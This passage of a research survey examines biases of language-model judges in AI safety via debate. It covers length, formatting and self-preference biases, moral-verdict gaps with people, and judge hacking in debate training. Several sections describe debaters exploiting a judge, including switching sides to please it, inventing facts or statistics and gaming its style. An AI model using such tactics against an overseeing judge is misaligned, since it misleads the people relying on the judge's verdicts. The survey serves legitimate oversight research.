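The correction also has to fit the judge. A length penalty that suits Llama 3.3 would strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar split among reward models that scored solutions to school mathematics problems. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the correct solution over an incorrect one 84.9% of the time when the correct one was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose. After a correction for length, the figures were 84.5% and 81.4%. A DeBERTa model had the opposite bias, choosing correctly 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise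 and 83.7% when it was verbose. The same correction brought it to about 46% on both, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because it had been relying on length.

Formatting can matter more than length. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred an answer in markdown (such as bold type and bullet points) to the same content in plain prose, by 0.40 to 0.76. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Correcting for length does not remove this preference. The critics in Google DeepMind's training runs started using bold type.

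### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour its own text or that of similar models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked it to models' ability to recognise their own text. A judge that often picks its own answers may write better ones, so researchers need an outside standard of quality to test for this bias.

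Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had two other models score answers from 20 models, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, with a bias of −0.229. Eight judges preferred their own text, nine preferred other models' text, and three were close to neutral. More capable judges were not reliably less biased. Bias fell by 31.5% on average when the judge compared the answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the majority decided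 the winner.

A judge may also favour text from models in its own family. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments by models from four families and compared how different judges treated the same candidate. Judges gave text from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Familiarity may explain much of this effect. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens of other text, and controlling for this difference reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat the link between familiarity and preference as a correlation, not as proof of the cause.

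### How much of it is real quality

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies came from judges' mistakes on hard questions. A judge that gets a hard question wrong often votes for its own wrong answer, but it may vote for another model's wrong answer nearly as often. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model, and counted as self-preference only the difference in how often the judge voted for each. This removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average.

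Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior chatbot answers a 39.1% chance of winning, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On news summaries, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured their own inferior summaries less than other models'. However, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

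The method works only if someone can tell which answer was worse. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues followed *Beyond the Surface* (2025) in having three other models vote on the better answer, and they acknowledge that those models may also be biased. Awuni and colleagues checked their results against human labels and still found a family effect. Many judges therefore probably have a real preference of a few points, well below what the early figures suggested.

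On an ethical question, the dispute is harder to settle. Suppose a Gemini judge prefers the case against reporting the friend, which a Gemini model wrote, while a Llama judge prefers the case for reporting. Roytburg and colleagues' test can't be used, because nobody can look up which argument is inferior. Awuni and colleagues' comparison still can, since it only compares judges with one another. But model families may lean towards different moral conclusions, and the Gemini judge may favour the Gemini argument because the judge would have reached the same conclusion. Roytburg and colleagues' test could rely on a human panel to choose the better argument, but it would then measure how far the judge departs from that panel, and another panel might choose the other argument.

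If both debaters are copies of one model, self-preference largely cancels between them, because each side gets the same advantage. But it can still favour some versions of a debater's argument over others. In Awuni and colleagues' data, text that was one standard deviation more predictable to the judge gained about 0.144 in log-odds, enough to raise an even chance to 53.6%. If this holds for moral arguments, then among four equally good versions of B's argument, the one closest to the judge's own prose will tend to earn slightly more reward. Training will make that version more probable, and do the same for A, so both debaters would drift towards the judge's style while the win rate stayed near 50%.

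### Debate speeches rated by models and people

Tests so far have measured whether irrelevant features change a verdict. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) measured how closely model judges agree with people about the overall quality of a debate speech. The 631 opening speeches covered 76 topics and averaged about 600 words. Human expert debaters delivered 152 of them, and automated systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and 23 models then did the same.

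Sternlicht and colleagues compared models with human annotators by replacing one annotator in a pair with a model and measuring its agreement with the other. Some models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with the remaining annotator at least as well as the two people had agreed with each other. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did poorly, which was less predictable.

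The strong judges ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as the annotators had, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. The lower scores wouldn't matter much in debate training, where the reward depends on which side wins. The agreement on ranking is encouraging, but GPT-2 and an expert debater are much easier to tell apart than two copies of the same modern model would be.

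Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five strong judges from different model families all rated them above the human experts' speeches. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because the judges included Claude and Llama models. No people rated the new speeches, so it's unclear whether they were better or whether the judges were rewarding their tidy structure of an opening, three arguments and a summary.

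An argument's place in a debate can affect its content, since an opening speech has no earlier speech to answer. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models rank all the arguments in a debate and compared their rankings with those from a formal method that scores each argument by what supports and attacks it. With plain instructions, the models' accuracy varied with an argument's length and its place in the debate. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning reduced both effects.

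### Text optimised against the judge

Almost none of these tests used texts written to exploit the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is a partial exception, because its researchers regenerated each manipulated debate until at least one of six model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A debater in training searches much harder for texts that move the judge.

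A low bias score before training may therefore not last. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 for length comes from 50 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash padded with elaboration. Training a debater against Claude might produce a different kind of padding that Claude does reward, such as raising and answering five weak objections. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of texts can rule this out, so developers would have to repeat the swap and length tests on what the debaters write throughout training.

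A judge's flip rate, which is how often its verdict changes when the two arguments swap positions, could rise during training even if the judge's weights are frozen and neither debater has learned to exploit the judge. If both debaters improve together, their arguments may become more evenly matched, and judges flip most on evenly matched pairs.

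## Comparisons of model and human verdicts on moral cases

A judge could pass every test for position, length and self-preference bias and still favour one side of a moral question more than people do. Such a judge would reward debaters for picking the side it favours if they choose their own sides, or for framing the case in terms that trigger its bias if the developer assigns them. The simplest check is to give models and people the same case, with no debate, and compare their answers. This check is indirect because a debate judge reads arguments first, and models can lose some of their neutrality when they act as judges.

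### Everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, built from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers say whether they were in the wrong. Models have trained on Reddit, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral story and discarded any story it still identified as coming from the forum. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 each. The verdicts are forum users' reactions to one person's account, and nobody asked them to reflect or hear the other side.

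Russo and colleagues put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had answered it. They compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models, 28 for the Claude models and 22 for a panel that pooled all ten. The models' answers were close to people's when more than 90% of people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models.

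Some of that rise is arithmetic. If a model gives the majority's answer every time, its gap is 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% do. If it always gave the minority's answer in the second case, its gap would be 55 points, only 10 points more. Near an even split, the measure therefore mostly reflects how one-sided the model's answers are and is a poor indicator of whether the model sides with the majority. Even the best models often gave one-sided answers on the most divisive dilemmas, settling on a single verdict that was usually "acceptable".

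With such a judge, the debater defending the person who posted would have a large advantage from the start. Other data show the same one-sidedness. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models share people's overall preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but apply them almost deterministically, whereas people's preferences are graded.

The models' reasons were also narrower. The ten values they cited most made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A language model extracted the values, so its biases may have affected the counts, but a difference this large probably isn't an artefact. Nobody has tested the effect on debaters, but in the insurance debate, B might do better with a model judge by arguing that the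 friend should be free to put things right himself than by raising a consideration that models seldom mention.

Russo and colleagues shrank the gap by drawing values at random from those people cite on a given topic and telling the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and in the dilemmas people agreed on least, it fell from 31 to 5. A developer could do the same for a debate judge, but would first have to collect people's reasons on each topic.

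### Weighing one patient against another

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had given to people, mostly from Western countries. In each choice, two patients need the only available kidney, and the respondent picks one. The patients in the first 14 pairs differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. In these pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. For eight of the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%.

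The models might have been uncertain with no way to express it, so the researchers added the option of flipping a coin. People used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but models hardly used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most among the models, did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

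A second experiment measured how models weigh one attribute against another. It used eight patient profiles, combining young or old, light or heavy drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People and models agreed on the best two profiles and the worst two. Among the middle four, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the reverse. People sometimes made exceptions, preferring an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

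A debater could easily exploit such a rule. With Llama as judge, a debater wins by establishing that the other patient drinks more, whatever the opponent says about age or health. The debater might also make up the drinking. Human judges would give the same claim some weight, but other facts could outweigh it.

The kidney study also shows that models can differ from people in which patient they choose, as well as in how decisively they choose. When one patient was better on every attribute, over 90% of people typically chose the same patient, and so did the models. In cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often preferred the patient most people rejected. These models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent on the waiting list.

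Fine-tuning on 3,960 choices by 132 people raised Qwen 3 14B's accuracy in predicting those people's later choices from 58.0% to 76.7%. A simple decision tree reached 77.6%, so the large model's general knowledge seems to have added nothing. The fine-tuned models also learned that people sometimes hesitate and flip a coin, but more than 60% of the flips they predicted were in cases where the person had made a choice.

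### Agreeing on blame and disagreeing on what follows

A comparison can find almost perfect agreement between model and human verdicts simply because it omits a follow-up question. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning. In their cases, Patient B's drinking, drug use, smoking or diet may have contributed to kidney disease, while Patient A has no such history. The human answers came from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

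When asked whether B was responsible for the behaviour, models and people gave nearly the same average rating, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. They differed on who should get the kidney. People chose A 67.6% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models without extended reasoning and 9.4% for models with it. In nearly all other cases, the models chose to decide at random. The models also considered it more unfair to decide based on B's behaviour, rating the unfairness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

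This seems to contradict the kidney study, in which models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues reworded the random option as "flip a coin" and got the same preference, so the wording doesn't explain the discrepancy. Their explanation is that the two patients differed in only one way, and the models would not choose on that basis. In the kidney study, the patients differed in ways that the models did treat as grounds for choosing. A model can therefore look rigid in one set of cases and undecided in another, depending on which facts it treats as relevant.

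Models were also much more sensitive than people to what B could have known. Among models without extended reasoning, the share choosing A fell from 37.4% when B knew the health risks to 12.6% when B had no easy way to learn of them. People's ratings of responsibility and fault barely changed. If this carries over to the friend's insurance claim, B could argue that the friend didn't realise his policy treated lost and stolen phones differently. That would probably soften a model judge more than a human panel.

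### Inaction and the answer "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, began by comparing GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set good consequences against a moral rule, people leaned towards doing nothing, and the models did so more strongly.

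In dilemmas that set self-interest against helping others, the models were more altruistic than people when altruism meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that helps others. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time in these cases, but about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

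Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", regardless of what "no" meant. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

For example, the question about the friend could be "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?", where "yes" to one means the same as "no" to the other. Suppose that 55% of people favour reporting, averaged over both wordings, and that the two wordings differ by 4.6 points. Then about 53% favour reporting under one wording and 57% under the other, a majority either way. A model with the same average, the largest gap (33.7 points) and a bias towards answering "no" would favour reporting 38% of the time when asked whether to report, and 72% of the time when asked whether to keep quiet. Out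 of eight votes, that is about three for reporting under the first wording and six under the second.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that the biases in models' yes-or-no moral verdicts may also affect a debate judge, even though a judge usually names a winner instead of answering yes or no. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models with 20 dilemmas, independently varying the question's wording, the order of the options and their labels. This separates a bias towards the word "no" from a bias towards a position on the page and a bias towards the affirmative verdict, whatever its label.

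On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 against "yes" when that option came first. Nearly all of this came from the word "yes" and its position, so neutral labels and balanced orders would remove most of it. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, at 0.08, but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. If a model like Luna judged the insurance debate, A would have an advantage just from defending "yes, report him". Swapping the order of the arguments wouldn't reveal this, because A defends "yes" in both orders. To detect it, researchers would also have to reword the question so that B defended "yes".

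These effects were largest where a model was close to undecided. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing how a case was presented altered models' verdicts about blame mainly in borderline cases. These findings are compatible with the one-sided answers in the Moral Dilemma Dataset, since a model can give one answer nearly every time under one wording and the opposite answer under another.

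One easy remedy would be to let a debate judge state its verdict in its own words, then have a separate model record which option it chose. Huang also collected models' decisions this way. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the decisions fitted well with the deciding models' graded ratings of the same options. But Huang did not test changes to the story itself, which a debater could retell.

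The biases toward inaction and answering "no" may come from chatbot training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final study in which Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed these biases, but the version without that tuning and one tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. A developer could try one of the versions without the biases as the judge, though the evidence comes from one model family.

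Some older comparisons are less reliable than they look. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views didn't hold up. People's moral verdicts also shift with the order of presentation, so a fair comparison has to vary the format for both models and people.

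### How people rate the models' reasoning

The same models often impress people who read their reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and 22 people without philosophical training to analyse 12 moral vignettes from earlier research. The researchers kept only the best human answer to each vignette, which made the comparison harder for the models. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs, answering questions that referred to both writers as "participants".

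No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of five questions, such as which answer weighed the considerations better, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. Its advantage in spotting the morally relevant features was 0.33 in log-odds, meaning it won about 58% of comparisons with the human answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to or better than a professional ethicist's.

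However, the vignettes had already picked out the relevant facts. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new scenarios that buried these facts among irrelevant ones, and several models were now significantly worse than people at finding them. Debate might make up for this weakness, since each debater has a reason to point out the facts that help its side, but a debater can also add distractions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

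Zhu and Lazar think the pessimists have overstated their case. They re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the considerations that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Essays by three leading models earned only 68% to 72% of the available marks. Zhu and Lazar argue that this scoring compared essays with checklists, so they asked the models to write checklists too. These covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed and included many relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out.

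This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a case, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well, since a model can list considerations without ranking them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2%, which suggests that the task doesn't separate good moral reasoners from poor ones. Another reason for caution is that *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that each model's explanations showed almost the same mix of types of moral reasoning across six quite different dilemmas, whereas people's reasoning varies with the case.

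### Matching verdicts and reasoning well

Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment to mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. Similarly, a judge could match every human moral verdict without reasoning soundly about any of them, or reason well and disagree with most people.

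The models that would allocate kidneys at random may be an example of the second. Hosseini and colleagues connect the models' answers to an egalitarian view that people deserve equal treatment whatever they did in the past, and note that there is no consensus that behaviour should affect who gets treatment. Most of the human participants disagreed with the models, so the models can't stand in for those participants, even though the disagreement doesn't make the models wrong. Debaters trained on such a judge would learn to satisfy an egalitarian, and it would be a mistake for a developer to describe the result as what people find convincing.

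The bias towards answering "no" is harder to defend. If a judge favours reporting a friend under one wording and keeping quiet under an equivalent one, at least one of its verdicts is wrong on any moral view. It also fails as a stand-in for human judges, because most people give the same verdict under both wordings.

There is little evidence so far that models match people's considered moral answers better than their first reactions. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) compared models with two sets of human votes on 100 dilemmas, one fast and intuitive and one more deliberate. Models agreed with the fast votes 62% to 88% of the time and with the deliberate votes about as often, though those voters hadn't heard two debaters argue.

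A judge that stands in for one population may also misrepresent another. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. A developer who used the Reddit verdicts or the US sample to correct a judge would fit it more closely to people whom models may already over-represent.

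## Debates on moral questions between models not trained to debate

A model's answer to a moral question shows which view it favors, but not how much a debate could change that view. Two studies had ordinary language models debate moral questions in front of a model judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines how the debaters behave, while *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether judges stay neutral on questions that divide people. In both studies, the debaters followed written instructions and were not trained on the verdicts, and no person judged any of the debates. Newer models have since replaced the ones used.

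### Measuring what the debaters believe

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions. They took 200 from MoralChoice, a collection of hard and easy moral scenarios, and 50 from MoCa, a set of scenarios from cognitive science papers. The other 50 were opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash later debated them.

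To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times, requiring a clear stance, and took its most common answer. Then they paraphrased the question and asked again. If any of the four models changed its answer, they dropped the question, which left 145. A "belief" here is an answer that a model gives consistently, and the researchers call their method relatively weak.

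This filter removed questions that models answer inconsistently, but it kept some that are hardly contested. In one, a judge decides whether to take a bribe and let a guilty defendant go. In another, a student decides whether to look up answers during an online exam. The results therefore cover both open and easy questions.

### Choosing the side the judge would like

Before each sequential debate, one model chose which side to defend. Its prompt told it to convince the judge and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with it. If a model ranked duty above revenge, for example, the prompt might describe a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the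 two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy. But the prompt told the models to win, and switching was a sensible way to do that, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do without the instruction. It is more relevant to training, where the reward gives debaters the same goal. A debater in training also wouldn't need a description of the judge, because it could learn from thousands of verdicts which side usually wins.

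Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate and was told to stay analytical and objective. Only the debaters saw the made-up descriptions of the judge, including the vindictive one. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to please a judge, but not whether this works.

### The second speaker's advantage

Each debater spoke three times, for about 200 words. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's speech before replying in the same round. In the simultaneous format, both wrote at the same time after reading only the earlier rounds.

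Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, and would win 163 or more only about 2% of the time. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates.

Carro and colleagues point out that the second speaker gets an extra chance to attack as well as the last word. Both probably matter, but the design allows another explanation. The opener chose its side after reading the misleading description of the judge, and the second speaker had to take the other side. An opener that switched to suit a vindictive judge then had to defend revenge in front of the real judge, Haiku, which had no such instructions. The second speaker may have won partly because it more often had the side Haiku preferred. Assigning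 the sides at random would remove this problem, but alternating who opened doesn't.

### Winning with the side one believes

In the simultaneous format, every model argued both sides of every case, so the researchers could compare how well it did when it believed its side and when it didn't. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 200 points means about a 76% chance of winning. The overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the side they believed.

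Carro and colleagues take this as support for the central claim of debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They count arguing against one's own belief as a form of lying, since nobody can say which answers are false. But Haiku, the judge, may share many of the debaters' beliefs, because chatbots tend to have similar training. A debater defending its own belief would then usually be defending the judge's as well.

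Another result fits the simpler explanation that Haiku mostly voted for the side it already preferred. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which were which. It tended to rate the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, although debaters won less often with them. That would be odd if Haiku was rewarding good arguments. The evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-5-chat read single arguments outside their debates and may judge arguments differently from Haiku.

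### The same side keeps winning

Haiku judged each case many times, with different models defending each side. Carro and colleagues measured the share of verdicts on each case that went to the side Haiku chose more often. This share can't fall below 50%, and a judge that ignored the arguments and tossed a coin would average more than that. The last column of the table gives this average.

| Format | Verdicts per case | Same side chosen | Coin tosses |
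|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The side a model argued seems to have mattered more than its skill as a debater. When Carro and colleagues tested which model in a pair was the stronger debater, they left out ties, where both had won equally often after swapping sides. In the simultaneous format, this left 185 of 870 contests (six pairs on 145 cases each), so most were apparently ties.

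The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. That is plausible, but they inferred those beliefs from the verdicts instead of asking Haiku for its own answers before the debates. Some of the consistency must also come from the easy cases. Nearly any judge would correctly vote against taking the bribe, whichever model argued for it. A better test would use only contested questions and record the judge's answer before the debate.

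### Judges that rarely call a tie

Radharapu and colleagues restricted themselves to questions that divide people. Their benchmark has ten sets of questions, two of them moral. One contains 43 dilemmas on which at most 70% of 25 crowdworkers agreed. The other contains 100 posts from r/AmITheAsshole on which people had split about evenly over whether the poster was in the wrong.

Five models each took several roles. When answering a question, a model could say it was debatable. When judging, it either compared two short answers written by another copy of itself or scored each answer separately out of ten. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy read the arguments in both orders and picked the winner. Judges could always call a tie. The table shows how often each model was neutral about the Reddit posts, counting equal scores as a tie.

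| Model | Answering | Comparing two answers | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 26% | 86% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 11% | 38% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 1% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 1% | 32% | 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 27% | 40% | 25.5% |

Four of the five models were much less neutral after a debate than when they answered on their own, and on the 43 dilemmas all five were. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in Carro and colleagues' experiments, called a tie in only about 1% of its verdicts on those dilemmas.

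This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Calling a question debatable expresses a view about the question, while a verdict on a debate also depends on how well each side argued. Someone who thinks it an open question whether to report the friend for the false insurance claim can still think A made the better case. The answerers' neutrality also depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't offer a neutral option, GPT-4o's share of neutral answers on the Reddit posts fell from 73% to 21%.

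Radharapu and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the spread of human answers, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and at most one when measured in bits. If people split evenly, a judge that always picks the same side scores about 0.31, and a judge that always calls a tie scores zero. Judges that compared two answers were further from the human spread than judges that scored each answer separately. As with the Moral Dilemma Dataset, much of this difference follows from how the measure is calculated, because people were nearly evenly divided. The judges assessed only short written answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a debate brings verdicts closer to people's.

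In a further test, each model judged debates between copies of the other models. Each judge's tie rate depended little on who was debating, and Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever argues. The tie rate does not establish this, because a judge could call a tie in 4% of debates whoever was debating and still choose a different winner whenever the debaters changed. Carro and colleagues tested only one judge, but their figures are better evidence because they record which side won.

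### How a fixed leaning affects the reward

Suppose the judge leans towards reporting the friend, and a proposer can choose its own answer. The proposer writes four versions, and the judge votes eight times on each. Each advantage below is a version's reward minus the average reward of the other versions.

| Version | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Careful case for reporting | 0.875 | +0.50 |
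| Careless case for reporting | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Careful case against reporting | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| Careless case against reporting | 0.125 | −0.50 |

The update makes the careless argument for reporting more probable and the careful argument against it less probable. Choosing the side the judge favours is worth 0.625 in reward, while arguing carefully is worth only 0.125, so the proposer will mostly learn to recommend reporting. If users of the finished model see only the proposer's first answer, they will get the judge's moral opinion, probably with a competent defence.

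Assigning the sides in advance removes most of this effect. The rule then compares arguments for not reporting only with each other, so the careful one gets an advantage of +0.125 over the careless one instead of a penalty. But the signal is weak, and it disappears if all eight of the judge's votes go to the same side whatever the debater writes.

### Whether a steady judge is harder to manipulate

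The judge's consistency may also be a strength. If its verdict hardly changes with the debaters, they can't gain much from bold type or invented statistics. The consistency figures could equally reflect resistance to such tactics or a failure to respond to good arguments.

A judge that gives the same verdict when the arguments change may be rejecting bad arguments or ignoring relevant facts. Suppose a judge keeps voting for reporting the friend after B makes up a statistic about how rarely insurers lose money on phones. A developer would want that. But if the judge also keeps voting for reporting after B proves that the insurer knew the phone was lost and paid anyway, it is ignoring a fact that ought to matter, even though its verdicts would look just as consistent.

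One way to separate the two is to test how a debate affects a judge that starts out wrong, which requires questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They gave model judges a true or false general belief about the topic, then recorded their answers to a specific question before and after a debate. The debaters wrote simultaneously because of the earlier result on second speakers.

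When given a true belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%. When given a false one, it fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The debate seems to have strengthened the judge's existing belief, whether true or false. Results varied between models. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions partly explain these mixed results, since they told judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

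People did better, with their accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, and about half of them had started with a false belief about the topic. This suggests that some model judges are harder to correct than people. But the claims were factual, and the people already held their beliefs, whereas the models were given theirs in a prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues had people and models rate speeches on subjects closer to moral questions, but no opponent answered the speeches. Neither experiment shows whether a model judge of a moral debate is harder to persuade than a person.

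How readily a model changes its verdict also depends on the debate format. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models discuss 1,000 Reddit dilemmas on which commenters had disagreed strongly. The models had to agree on who was to blame, with no separate judge. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 abandoned its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude and Gemini abandoned theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed the most of the three. Each vote already cast for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about nine, but hardly changed Claude's.

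A judge's leaning is just as hard to guess from research on other models. Before hearing any argument, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 79% to 85% of these dilemmas. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 131 dilemmas from the same forum, on which human ratings were neutral on average, and three of the models leaned towards blaming the poster. GPT-4o's average was 2.86 on a scale where 3 is neutral and lower scores blame the poster. The two results don't conflict, because the models and the wording of the question differed, but developers therefore have to measure the leaning of their chosen judge with the prompt they plan to use. Rewriting the prompt may not remove the leaning. When GPT-4o was given personas of different ages, nationalities and politics, the amount of blame changed, but every group still leaned towards blaming the poster on average.

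## Debate training on questions with known answers

Researchers mostly test debate on questions with known answers, although developers want to use it on questions they can't check. Known answers let researchers see when a debater's reward rises while its answers get worse, which is the sign of judge hacking.

In their 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines four counts: correct answers the judge accepts (*TP*), correct answers it rejects (*FN*), wrong answers it accepts (*FP*), and wrong answers it rejects (*TN*).

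MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The difference may not show up in plain accuracy. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 72 of them along with 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 73% of the time, but it accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its MCC is 0 and a proposer can learn nothing from it. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones is right 80% of the time, only 7 percentage points more, but its MCC is 0.54.

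### A judge fitted to human verdicts

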